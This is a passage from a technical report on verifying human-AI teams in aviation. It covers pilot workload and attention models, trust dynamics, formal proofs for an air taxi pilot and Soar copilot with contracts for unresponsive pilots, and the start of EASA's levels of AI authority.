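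Good descriptions did not guarantee good choices either. The model that chose paths best was the same version of GPT-5 that scored the descriptions. It gave its own descriptions an average score of 0.85, but a majority of human raters accepted its chosen action in only 68 per cent of scenes. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45 per cent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones will probably recognise more hazards. Wrong explanations would then be rarer, but operators might also check explanations less.

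Both studies deal with free language by restricting part of the exchange. On the boat, the model could write freely but had to choose from a list of paths that software had already checked for open water. An analyst can verify properties of that list without interpreting the explanation. In the nursing game, the program turned free text into a few types of fact, which a computer could compare with the log. This translation lost the advice, and someone would have to design new types of fact for every new task. A language model also does part of the translation and can misread what the person wrote.

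Any handover information that remains in free language has to be tested on the people who will receive it. Researchers could pause a simulation just after a handover, hide the displays, and ask the new operator about the goal, the current state, the actions under way, what is uncertain and who is in control. They could then compare the answers with the truth before letting the operator continue. Some of the handover explanations should be fluent but wrong, so that researchers can measure how often operators notice the errors.

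## How do simulations predict workload, attention and trust?

Simulations are better at ranking two cockpit designs than at showing that either is safe. They imitate an operator's work second by second, so they can include the delays and interruptions that Bolton's models of procedures and messages leave out. But someone has to supply numbers for how demanding each task is, where the operator looks and how much the operator trusts the machine, and few of these come from well-tested sources.

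### Tasks, timings and scores

A task network is a flow chart that a computer can run. Each task has a trigger, a duration, a workload score and sometimes a chance of failure. Links between tasks determine which one comes next. Tools such as IMPRINT, which the US Army developed, run the same mission many times, drawing the uncertain durations and events at random.

The scores often come from a scale that McCracken and Aldrich published in 1984. It rates visual, auditory, cognitive and motor demand separately, from 0 to 7. Leiden and Best (2005), in *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety*, give the values. Detecting an image scores 1.0 for visual demand, reading 5.9 and continuous scanning 7.0. For each type of demand,

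average workload = Σ (score × duration) / total time.

Suppose an autopilot takes over from a pilot who was flying by hand. On this scale, hand flying might score 5.4 for following the instruments, 1.0 for simple thinking and 2.6 for adjusting the controls. Monitoring the autopilot might score 7.0 for scanning and 4.6 for judging whether anything is wrong. The last column of the table assumes that the autopilot fails at a random moment and that the pilot notices the next time they look.

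| What the pilot does | Visual | Cognitive | Motor | Total | Average delay in noticing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies by hand | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 9.0 | Not applicable |
| Monitors constantly | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0 | 11.6 | None |
| Looks for 5 s in every 15 s | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.9 | 3 s |
| Looks for 5 s in every minute | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 25 s |

The automation removes one task but adds the task of monitoring it, so whether workload rises or falls depends on how often the pilot checks it. An analyst who assumes that the pilot rarely checks will report a large drop in workload, but the same assumption means the pilot will be slow to take over if the automation fails.

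These averages can be calculated without a simulation, but a simulation becomes useful when radio calls arrive at random and a pilot who is busy reading a chart delays the next look at the autopilot. The analyst then has to decide what an overloaded pilot does. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) describes two simulation tools that predicted similar workloads for pilots in the same air traffic scenarios. For the controllers, one tool predicted much higher workload than the other, possibly because, unlike people, it could not postpone tasks until a less busy time.

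### Why two workloads cannot simply be added

Most people can talk while driving on a quiet road, but not read. Multiple resource theory explains this by dividing mental capacity into partly separate resources. Its author sets out four divisions (Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*):

| Division | One resource | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking | Choosing and carrying out actions |
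| Code | Spatial | Verbal |
| Sense | Sight | Hearing |
| Type of vision | Focal, for reading and recognising objects | Ambient, for sensing movement and orientation |

In a simple version of the theory,

interference = demand of task A + demand of task B + overlap.

Each task's demand is 0 if the task is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The overlap is the number of divisions, from 0 to 4, in which the two tasks need the same resource.

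Suppose a pilot is following a difficult flight path on a display when an easy text message arrives. The demands of the two tasks add up to 3. If the pilot has to read the message, both tasks need perception, sight and focal vision, so the interference score is 6. If a voice reads the message aloud, the tasks share only perception, and the score falls to 4 even though neither task has become easier.

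A test in a driving simulator supported much of this. People drove on roads of three levels of difficulty while doing a second task, presented by sound or on a high or low screen. A version of the formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how much the second task impaired their responses to hazards, and 92 per cent of the variation in how well they did the second task. It failed to predict how well they kept to their lane. Wickens says this is because that version left out ambient vision, which helps a driver to stay in lane while glancing down, and because the drivers protected their steering at the expense of the other task.

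This is a problem for modular verification, in which engineers check each component separately and then combine the results. They can do this with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component is guaranteed to do if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. One supplier might show that its navigation display requires 4 of the pilot's 7 units of visual capacity, and another that its radio panel also requires 4. Each is acceptable alone, but using both at once would require 8 units, more than the pilot has. Besides listing every type of demand, a contract would have to cover when the tasks occur and which one the pilot puts first. Wang and Pinto note that finding the workload of two simultaneous tasks typically means collecting new ratings for the combination, and that methods for calculating it have had little validation.

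The right calculation also depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Wickens and colleagues summarise three simulator experiments in which people flew while making decisions of varying difficulty. Adding up all the demands predicted how loaded people felt (average correlation 0.61) better than how much their flying suffered (0.42). A model that penalised overlapping use of resources predicted the effect on flying (0.66) better than felt workload (0.21). A pilot can therefore feel comfortable when two visual tasks are about to interfere with each other, or feel very busy and still fly well.

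There is also no agreed limit beyond which workload becomes unsafe. One common simulation tool sets the limit at a score of 7 for each type of demand, while a helicopter study used 10. Boeing researchers reported that pilots start dropping tasks when they are busy more than 80 per cent of the time, but gave no specific data to support this.

### Where a pilot looks

The table for the autopilot simply assumed how often the pilot looked. The SEEV model tries to predict it from four properties of a display: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In the version that Leiden and Best give,

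chance of looking = s × salience − ef × effort + (ex × expectancy × v × value),

where s, ef, ex and v are weights. Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is mainly how far the eyes have to move. Expectancy depends on how often the information changes, and value on how much it matters to the task.

Because the model multiplies expectancy by value, a display that hardly ever changes attracts few looks even when it is important. A display with a value of 3 and an expectancy of 0.1 scores 0.3, while a less important display that changes constantly, with a value of 1 and an expectancy of 1, scores 1. A panel that shows the status of very reliable automation is important but rarely changes, so the model predicts that skilled pilots will neglect it.

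*Human Performance Models of Pilot Behavior* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2005) describes a test with eight pilots in which the model explained on average 85 per cent of the variation in where they looked. Adding effort as a factor in the model did not improve the fit, which suggests that these pilots looked where the information was, however far away. Those who departed most from the model's predictions flew less accurately and were worse at detecting hazards.

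### Adding memory and reasoning

A cognitive architecture is a general program for simulating a mind, to which the analyst adds knowledge of a particular job. One of the best known is ACT-R, which stores facts that fade or get confused with similar ones, and rules such as "if the altitude is wrong, correct it". Only one rule can act at a time. When several apply, the program picks the one with the highest

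utility = P × G − C + noise,

where P is the estimated chance that the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the cost, usually in time. The modelled pilot can learn P from experience. If G is 20 and a look costs 1, checking a display that has proved useful half the time has a utility of 9. If it has been useful only one time in 50, the utility is −0.6, and the modelled pilot will usually do something else.

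MIDAS, which began as a joint project of NASA and the US Army, puts more emphasis on how operators manage several tasks at once. In the Air MIDAS version, the modelled pilot can pursue only a limited number of goals at a time. If a more urgent goal arrives when the pilot is at that limit, the pilot abandons the oldest one. Tasks whose combined demand would exceed 7 have to wait.

### NASA's comparison of five models

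In the early 2000s, NASA gave five teams the same two problems. The first was to explain why airline crews took wrong turns while taxiing in poor visibility at a simulated Chicago O'Hare airport, where they made 12 major errors in 54 trials. The second was to predict where pilots would look during a landing approach, with and without a new display that showed the terrain as a three-dimensional picture.

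| Model | Explanation of wrong turns | Variation in gaze explained | Weakness in the gaze model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Pilots short of time use quick rules of thumb | 68–93% | Followed a script for the second pilot |
| ACT-R with IMPRINT | Pilots forget or confuse the route | 69–86% | Left out the map's changes of direction, so looked at it too little |
| Air MIDAS | Too many tasks, fading memory, or different beliefs about the clearance | 31–77% | Took its basic scan pattern from real pilots' eye movements |
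| D-OMAR | Habit or expectation takes over | Not reported | Looked out of the window too often |
| A-SA, which includes SEEV | Pilots lose track of where they are | 36–64% | Looked at the map and out of the window too little |

The percentages aren't a fair way to rank the models, because the teams used different flights and measures, and Air MIDAS had the advantage of using the pilots' own scan patterns. There were also only three pilots to compare with. In the last part of the descent through cloud, they spent 19, 34 and 49 per cent of their time looking at the new display. D-OMAR predicted 28 per cent, which is close to the average but doesn't describe any of the three well. A safety argument has to cover the pilots at both ends of that range.

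All five models also assumed that if the modelled pilot looked at a number for long enough, the number entered memory. Air MIDAS made one in ten routine glances fail, but the modellers chose that rate themselves. None of the models could therefore reproduce the behaviour of the test-track drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and hit it.

Some of the taxiing models produced error rates as well as causes. The ACT-R model implied that pilots with 4.2 seconds to choose a turn would get it wrong about 13 per cent of the time. But NASA had not asked the teams to predict the error rate seen in its simulator. Modellers generally had to set up the circumstances for an error, because cockpit procedures catch most ordinary slips. The D-OMAR team, for instance, kept the modelled first officer too busy to remind the captain of the next turn, and the captain then turned the wrong way out of habit.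 The team went back to the recordings of real crews and found support for this explanation.

A-SA treats the errors as failures of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It gives awareness a value, SA, between 0 and 1, and calculates

chance of a wrong turn = 1 − (SA + (1 − SA) × chance that a guess is right).

If "turn towards the terminal" is right 80 per cent of the time, a pilot who follows that rule without knowing where the aircraft is will still make most turns correctly, so correct turns are weak evidence that a pilot knows the aircraft's location. Foyle and colleagues add that the unusual taxi routes created by O'Hare's layout contributed to the errors there. Pilots who guess well at most airports may not realise they are guessing until they reach an airport where the guess is wrong.

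Leiden and Best conclude that such models are better at comparing designs than at judging whether one is ready to build. In 2013, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 187 publications on pilot models and found validation data for only 43 per cent of the modelling efforts. They found it for 3 of the 15 efforts to model situation awareness and none of the 7 to model communication. Of the 17 efforts to model pilot error, none measured how closely its predictions matched the errors pilots made.

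### How trust limits what an operator sees

A fixed trust score cannot represent an operator who learns from the machine. In a dynamic model, the machine's performance changes the operator's trust, trust changes how much the operator relies on it, and reliance determines how much of its performance the operator observes. Lee and Moray fitted an early model to people running a simulated industrial process. Trust depended on its previous level, on how well the system was working and had worked before, and on present and past faults. A much simpler version shows how the loop behaves:

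new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (outcome − old trust),

where the outcome is 1 if the operator sees the machine get something right and 0 if the operator sees it fail. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the operator sees ten correct results in a row. Trust rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.95. Suppose also that the operator checks a share of results equal to 1 − trust, which is now 5 per cent.

A software update then makes one result in ten wrong. The operator will go through about 200 results before checking a wrong one, and will miss about 19 other errors by then. With trust still at 0.5, the operator would have found an error after about 20 results. The loop can also keep trust low, because an operator who distrusts the machine and does the work by hand never sees it improve.

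The numbers are invented, and some failures are obvious without a check, but a similar mechanism has had a small test in a cockpit. Lüdtke and Osterloh modelled "learned carelessness", in which pilots drop a safety check that never finds anything. Wickens and colleagues describe how the model and one real pilot each revised a flight plan 24 times. The vertical part of the route contained a fault in the first and last trials. The model predicted that the pilot would be skipping the vertical check by trial 13, and he stopped checking after about trial 12. He later started again, which the model had not predicted, and in the last trial he opened the right page but missed the fault. Lüdtke and Osterloh then revised the model until it matched 23 of the 24 trials. Matching the data used to revise it is much weaker evidence than the original prediction, and a test with one pilot can't show how common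 the pattern is.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Workload scores can understate the effort of monitoring. According to a review that Wang and Pinto cite, people's own reports and measurements of blood flow in the brain show that staying vigilant is hard work. On this account, people miss more signals over time because they use up their capacity for attention. Boredom may add to the problem. Researchers have usually attributed it to repetitive tasks that need constant attention, but more recent work suggests that having too little to do, as when passively watching an autonomous system, also causes it.

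A simulation that treats every fall in workload as an improvement will miss this. In the autopilot example, the pilot who looked once a minute had the lowest workload score and took longest to notice a failure. A better model would make the chance of missing a signal depend on how long the pilot has been watching and how rarely anything has happened.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system that would estimate a submarine technician's workload from the boat's own data. The technician reviews alerts from an AI system that looks for cyber attacks. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high workload, and the AI system would then handle more of the low-risk alerts itself. Conklin and colleagues say their central claim, that such data predict how well people review alerts, is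 a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Their rules also assume that technicians have the most capacity to review alerts when they have little else to do. Vigilance research gives reason to doubt this, because people may be most likely to miss something during a long, quiet watch. A test would have to include both quiet and busy watches.

Conklin and colleagues recognise that hiding alerts could teach the technician to approve whatever the AI system decides. They would therefore require regular reviews of a sample of cases and log every hidden alert. Required reviews make how often an operator checks results depend less on trust. In the earlier example, an operator who had to check a random 20 per cent of results would find an error after about 50 results instead of 200, provided they still checked properly.

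### Are these concepts only "folk models"?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, are among the critics who dismiss workload, trust and situation awareness as "folk" models. They argue that terms such as "complacency" replace one label with another, can't be proved wrong, and get applied to situations they weren't meant for. An investigator might blame a pilot's missed warning on complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. That explanation would fit any missed warning, and it doesn't help a designer decide what to change.

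Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. According to Wang and Pinto, they cited computational models and psychological theory as well as the experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested a testable definition of complacency: a person monitoring automation is complacent if they check it less often than they should and perform measurably worse as a result. An experimenter can count the checks separately from the missed failures, which avoids the circular argument of inferring complacency from the failures it is meant to explain.

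The reply is strongest for workload. The simulator experiments could have found no relation between summed demand and felt workload, but they found a fairly strong one. They also support part of the criticism, because "workload" turned out to cover two things that need different models. In another study, See and Vidulich simulated an air-to-ground attack and compared their workload model's predictions with people's ratings. The predictions did not correlate well with rated workload but, surprisingly, did correlate with how well people said they understood the situation. Because of results like this, and because so few models of situation awareness have been validated, a claim that a display "improves awareness" should carry little weight in a safety case unless the manufacturer also shows what pilots notice or do differently.

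### Simulating a cockpit with one pilot

Removing the second pilot from an airliner changes workload, attention and checking. Wang and Pinto found only a few attempts to predict the effects. One simulated an approach and landing at Denver and compared the number of tasks and the workload with those of today's two-pilot crew. Another, called PAWS, simulates a whole flight and calculates the share of time each person or machine is busy. Analysts can vary how much work is automated and add unexpected events. In an older study of advanced military helicopters, test pilots flew simulators alone, and their workload rose despite the new technology.

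These methods can show whether one person has time for the work, but that person also has to choose the right actions. Schoppek and Boehm-Davis used ACT-R to predict which autopilot modes pilots would use in a descent, then had five commercial pilots each fly it alone on a desktop simulator. Wickens and colleagues report that one of the five behaved as predicted in one scenario and three in the other. The pilots switched modes more often than the model did and missed altitude restrictions. Schoppek and Boehm-Davis attribute this partly to airline pilots normally working in pairs, and the keyboard and mouse may also have hindered them. Five pilots are too few to estimate reliably how often a lone pilot would make such mistakes, but a count of tasks would not have revealed them.

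In the D-OMAR taxiing model, the captain made a mistake when the first officer was too busy to give a reminder. If an AI copilot is to give those reminders to a captain flying alone, the simulation has to include when it speaks, whether the captain listens, and what happens when a reminder is wrong.

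## How has a pilot working with an AI copilot been verified?

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) treated the pilot of a simulated air taxi and a software copilot as two components, each with a contract. They used a computer to prove from these contracts that the pair would deal correctly with a faulty position sensor, as long as the pilot answered every warning. They did not test whether real pilots would do so. They used a second tool to check the copilot's own program.

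The copilot is AI in the older sense of a program that follows hand-written rules, rather than a neural network or a language model. The engineers wrote the rules in Soar, a cognitive architecture like ACT-R. They modelled the pilot much more simply, mainly as someone who answers the copilot's messages.

### From crew training to requirements

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, a set of skills for communicating and making decisions as a crew. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built two of its rules into the copilot. Under the first, a crew member who passes on information waits for the other to acknowledge it, which helps establish common ground. Under the second, the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision. In a survey that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite, most pilots agreed that automation should follow the rules of crew resource management.

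The engineers applied these rules to two emergencies. In one, the copilot detects that GPS has become unreliable among tall buildings. In the other, the pilot aborts a landing after seeing a damaged vehicle on the pad, and the copilot offers routes to other sites.

For the GPS failure, the rules mean the copilot must tell the pilot about the bad sensor and then wait for a decision. The interface therefore needs a warning and a way for the pilot to agree or disagree. One resulting safety requirement is that the aircraft keeps using the same sensor if the pilot disagrees.

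### Two contracts and a proof

The aircraft can find its position from GPS, a laser scanner (lidar) or an inertial unit that tracks its movements. The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it gives is close enough to the position given by at least one other sensor. So if the lidar and the inertial unit drifted in the same way, the copilot would report a correct GPS as faulty.

The pilot and the copilot each have an assume-guarantee contract. For the GPS, the pilot's contract is

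copilot reported the GPS unreliable one step ago ⇔ pilot now answers "agree" or "disagree".

The copilot's contract has two main parts:

- It recommends another sensor only if that sensor is reliable.
- It switches to the sensor it recommended one step ago if the pilot agrees that the current one is unreliable. Otherwise it keeps the current sensor.

The engineers put these contracts into an architecture model, which describes the pilot, the copilot, the sensors and the messages between them. They then used a tool called AGREE to try to prove properties of the whole team from the contracts, without searching the copilot's program. Working from the contracts limits state explosion in large systems.

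One of the nine properties they proved was that an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. For the GPS, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the GPS is in use and unreliable, it was already unreliable one step ago, and a reliable sensor was available then.
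2. The GPS was also in use one step ago. The copilot could not have just switched to it, because it recommends only reliable sensors.
3. The copilot reported the GPS unreliable one step ago, so the pilot has now answered "agree" or "disagree".
4. If the pilot had agreed, the copilot would have switched to the reliable sensor.
5. The GPS is still in use, so the pilot disagreed.

### What the proof assumed about the pilot

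The third line of the argument depends entirely on the pilot's contract, which assumes that the pilot answers every warning exactly one step later and never answers without a warning. The contract gives this delay in model steps, not seconds, so it can't be compared directly with measured response times.

The contract doesn't require the pilot to be right. All nine properties still hold if the pilot wrongly rejects a warning and keeps flying with a bad GPS signal. They also hold if the pilot agrees with every warning without checking, which is a real risk given how often the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions. The proof therefore shows that the pilot makes the final choice of sensor, but not that the aircraft ends up using the right one.

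Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the pilot's contract as a statement of expected behaviour, because engineers can't impose requirements on a person. A simulator study with human operators could validate that statement, but they don't report one. The interface can enforce some expectations, for example by greying out the option to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing, but it can't make a busy pilot answer a warning.

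### Checking the copilot's rules

The proof also assumes that the copilot satisfies its own contract. To check this, the engineers wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of the nuXmv model checker. Each Soar rule has conditions and an action. For instance, one rule proposes the take-off action when the aircraft is in its take-off phase, is flying vertically and has the throttle below 0.9. The translated rule specifies when the copilot can move from one state to another.

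The verification used 24 queries for the GPS failure and 26 for the aborted landing. One query checked whether a GPS error above the limit always leads the copilot to mark the sensor as unreliable.

The formal checks and simulations found nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. The copilot missed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" because other software was handling it. The throttle rules covered values above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. Two errors were in the translation, where a wrongly declared variable made false properties pass. Another error, in the pilot's contract, had the pilot choosing a new landing site one step too late.

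Another design error undermines the proof about the GPS. The copilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it, although the proof relies on that check. A pilot who agreed to stop using a faulty GPS could have ended up with another faulty sensor.

The two parts of the verification also don't match exactly. The engineers developed the copilot's program in parallel with the architecture model, and the program had no "recommended sensor". They therefore could not check the contract as written, and instead checked that the copilot changes sensors only when one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

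The model checker also needed a description of how the aircraft behaves, which the engineers took from a flight simulator. Without it, the search produced counterexamples such as full throttle with no gain in height, or a sensor error that disappeared before the copilot could diagnose it. The first is unrealistic for a working aircraft, but brief sensor errors can happen when GPS reception comes and goes among tall buildings, so excluding them could hide a real problem.

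### When the pilot doesn't answer

The team proof has the form

(pilot's contract ∧ copilot's contract) → team property.

If the pilot breaks the contract, the statement is still true but no longer guarantees the team property. The aircraft may still be safe, but the engineers have to show that another way.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extended the air taxi study by adding a silent pilot to the architecture model as a fault. Two team requirements then failed. One was that the pilot responds to warnings, which a silent pilot breaks by definition. The other was the property about unreliable sensors staying in use. The tool found this counterexample:

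| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Is it reliable? | No | No |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Does the property hold? | Yes | No |

The copilot had found a reliable sensor but kept waiting for permission to use it, because neither contract covered the case where the pilot never answers.

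*A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations* (Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues, 2014) had already proposed adding operator errors to formal models for the life-support system of a European laboratory on the International Space Station, but the method had not yet been evaluated. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* reports that the engineers on the air taxi project also analysed late answers as a fault.

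To cover late and missing answers, the pilot's contract has to allow "no answer yet", and the copilot's contract needs a time limit:

| Pilot's response | Original contracts | Contracts with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in time | Copilot switches sensor | Copilot switches sensor |
| Disagrees in time | Copilot keeps the sensor | Copilot keeps the sensor |
| Never answers | Not covered | Copilot switches when time runs out and tells the pilot |
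| Disagrees after the limit | Not covered | Copilot switches back, if the pilot is to have the final say |

The team property then has to change too. An unreliable sensor may stay in use beyond the time limit only if the pilot disagreed or there was no reliable alternative. This version can be proved without assuming that the pilot ever answers.

Ganeriwala and colleagues gave their copilot a rule of this kind. The copilot switches sensors by itself if the error is in the most serious range and the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds. They demonstrated this in simulation but did not report a new proof of the team property. The rule as they describe it would not have applied in their counterexample, because the errors there were in two less serious ranges.

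Five seconds is also short compared with the 8 to 11 seconds that pilots in the simulator studies described earlier took to respond to alerts that needed immediate action. If air taxi pilots are similar, the copilot will often switch before they have decided, and they will have the final say only if they can easily switch back. A longer limit would give them more time but leave the aircraft using a bad sensor for longer. Engineers would need response times from real pilots to choose between these risks.

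A contract can also include a probability, such as "the pilot answers within ten seconds in 95 per cent of cases". Verification then gives the probability that the team behaves safely. This accounts for slow pilots without assuming that pilots never answer, but someone has to measure how often pilots answer in time.

### Checking decisions in human-drone teams

The air taxi engineers checked how a pilot and a copilot exchange information. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) instead checks whether the machine makes acceptable decisions when no option is clearly best. Its test case is a team of people and drones working in uncertain conditions. The paper uses MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents, to check a drone's decisions against logical rules about safety, human control and ethics.

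When a decision breaks a rule, the model checker produces a counterexample. The counterexample and simulation results are meant to show an engineer why the system should allow or refuse an action. The paper presents the method as a step towards evidence for certification. A counterexample gives a certification authority something more specific to examine than a general assurance that the system behaves responsibly. But the evidence comes from formal models and simulations, so it can't validate assumptions about how the people in the team will behave.

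### Models that run during the mission

Engineers can also run a model during a mission to help the operator. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues did this for a person supervising a swarm of delivery drones. Their model includes each drone's battery level, distance from base, current task and chance of failure. It uses the latest data from the simulated swarm to calculate the probability that all the deliveries will succeed. The operator can also ask how adding a drone would change this probability.

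Exact calculation becomes too slow as drones are added. With five deliveries close to base, the model had about 1,100 states for one drone and 12 billion for five. An exact check of four drones took almost three days, and with five the computer ran out of memory. Gu and colleagues therefore used statistical model checking, which estimates the probability from many random runs of the model. For up to four drones, it produced estimates within a second, and they differed from the exact results by at most 2 per cent. All the data came from a simulator, so these results do not show whether the model matches real drones.

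Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, tested a similar model with 60 people recruited online. Each person supervised two simulated missions of 40 deliveries, one with predictions and one without. The prediction, shown on screen, was the time by which the model gave a 99 per cent chance of finishing.

| Average result | Without predictions | With predictions |
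|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 38.80 | 39.55 |
| Mission time | 329 s | 314 s |
| Drones in use | 5.79 | 6.10 |
| Cost per delivery | £52.85 | £52.83 |
| Workload score | 4.74 | 4.77 |

The predictions helped slightly without noticeably increasing workload. Abioye and colleagues did not study how prediction accuracy affects operators. They also removed unexpected drone losses from the scenario to reduce stress, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice a bad prediction when something went wrong.

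Both swarm models leave out the operator's attention, workload and beliefs. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, is developing an interface that needs a model of them. According to the company's *going farther with manned unmanned teaming* (2025), the interface will decide what to show, and when, based on how urgent the information is and how much mental capacity the operator has at that moment. A wrong estimate of that capacity could delay a message the operator needs.

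A model that runs during a mission only has to cover the current situation, so it can be used even when there are too many possible missions to search. But an authority has to decide on approval before the mission begins, so it would need evidence that the model's predictions are accurate across the expected conditions and that operators respond to them sensibly.

### Copilots that learn or use language

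Ganeriwala and colleagues also let their copilot learn when to warn the pilot. It always warns about errors in the most serious range and never about normal ones. For two ranges in between, it learns whether to warn from the pilot's answers, counting an accepted warning as a reward and a rejected one as a penalty.

With three sensors and two ranges, the copilot has only six yes-or-no preferences to learn, so an engineer could check all 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Davis reports that after an earlier version learned one pilot's preferred warning threshold, the engineers proved each requirement again for the resulting system. The 2025 architecture model includes the messages the copilot learns from, but not the learning itself.

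The pilot in the learning experiments was a script with fixed preferences. A real pilot might reject a warning because of a heavy workload, and the copilot would then learn to stay silent about similar errors. Its silence could mean either that the sensor is fine or that this pilot has rejected such warnings before. Ganeriwala and colleagues partly address this by displaying what the copilot has learned, but that helps only if a busy pilot looks at it.

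In this field, language models serve mainly as tools for engineers. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn ordinary language into Soar rules. If engineers freeze these rules before flight, they can check them the same way as hand-written ones. Collins Aerospace (2025) has built an assistant that repairs AGREE models, and says it cuts validation from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Neither tool is a copilot that talks to a pilot in flight.

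Work on more realistic pilot models is at an earlier stage. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three small Soar and ACT-R models by hand into a form that nuXmv can check, but did not run the automatic verification. One model decides whether to eat or drink, another recalls facts, and the third solves a puzzle with water jugs. The translations leave out learning and random memory failures, which are among the main reasons to want such a model of a pilot. A pilot model of this kind could eventually replace the assumption that the pilot will answer.

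A copilot based on a neural network or a language model would break some steps of the 2021 verification:

| Step | Learned warning preferences | Language model as copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Take requirements from crew training | Still works | Still works |
| Prove team safety from contracts | Still works if the copilot keeps its contract | Needs a fixed meaning for each message |
| Translate and check the copilot's rules | Works for the fixed rules and a small set of learned preferences | No explicit rules to translate |
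| Validate the pilot's contract | Repeat if learning changes how pilots respond | Repeat with free-text messages and after major updates |

The team proof doesn't depend on how the copilot works inside, so the main loss is the evidence that the copilot meets its contract. Tests can provide some of that evidence, but unlike the search of the Soar rules, they don't cover every case.

Engineers could keep part of the proof by having a small program with fixed rules switch the sensors. The language model could explain the problem and suggest a sensor, but the program would switch only if the sensor was reliable and the pilot had pressed "agree". The property about who authorised the switch would then hold whatever the language model wrote. A convincing but wrong explanation could still influence whether the pilot pressed "agree" or "disagree".

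## What do aviation regulators ask for when AI shares the work?

Regulators in Europe and the United States expect a manufacturer to specify which tasks a pilot will share with an AI system, and to make sure a qualified pilot can do their part. Neither has finished its rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first proposal in November 2025, two months after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published guiding principles. EASA classifies an AI system mainly by how much authority it has. The FAA asks, for each task, whether the pilot has to watch the automation and whether the pilot could do the task instead.

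### EASA's levels of AI

EASA has developed its scheme in a series of concept papers, which manufacturers can use as guidance until there are binding rules. In the 2024 edition, EASA divides AI systems into three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | Name | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the person with information | Decides and carries out every action |
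| 1B | Cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and carries out every action |
| 2A | Cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
| 2B | Collaboration | Works towards a shared goal under a division of work that can change | Shares the work, oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a human safeguard | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors, possibly from a distance |
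| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

Level 1 and Level 2 systems differ in who acts. However good a Level 1 system's advice is, the pilot still has to move the controls. A Level 2 system can select an action and carry it out, although the pilot remains accountable for the flight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also includes a Level 0 for AI that processes information without any link to a decision.

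EASA's 2024 guidance limits how critical an AI system's function can be. At first, EASA will accept software trained on labelled examples only in parts that don't need the two strictest levels of development rigour. Those levels normally apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous, so a learned system would be restricted to functions whose failure is "major" at worst.

The grade can depend on an operator model, as it did for MCAS. A manufacturer that assumed very attentive pilots could therefore use a learned system in a role that a more realistic assumption would rule out.

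### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA distinguishes between the tasks an AI system could be given and the tasks it has at a particular moment. The set of possible tasks is fixed at both Level 2A (cooperation) and Level 2B (collaboration). At Level 2A, the designer also decides in advance who does what at each stage, while at Level 2B the pilot and the system can redistribute the tasks as they go.

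In EASA's example of collaboration, the AI system manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not use the throttle. A task may pass from one to the other, but only one may have it at a time. The Norwegian boat that blended joystick and automatic commands during a handover would not fit this rule.

Even when the pilot and the AI system have separate tasks, those tasks affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, and the AI system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes. A pilot who doesn't expect this response could mistake it for a fault. If the division of work can change during the descent, the pilot also has to keep track of whether the AI system is managing the speed.

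This is why EASA treats communication as essential for collaboration but not for cooperation. EASA says collaboration also requires "shared situation awareness", although an AI system has only a "situation representation". The air taxi copilot, which switched sensors when the pilot agreed, resembles a 2A system because its division of work was fixed. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, puts the point where AI may stop being "just more automation" between 2A and 2B.

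### The November 2025 proposal

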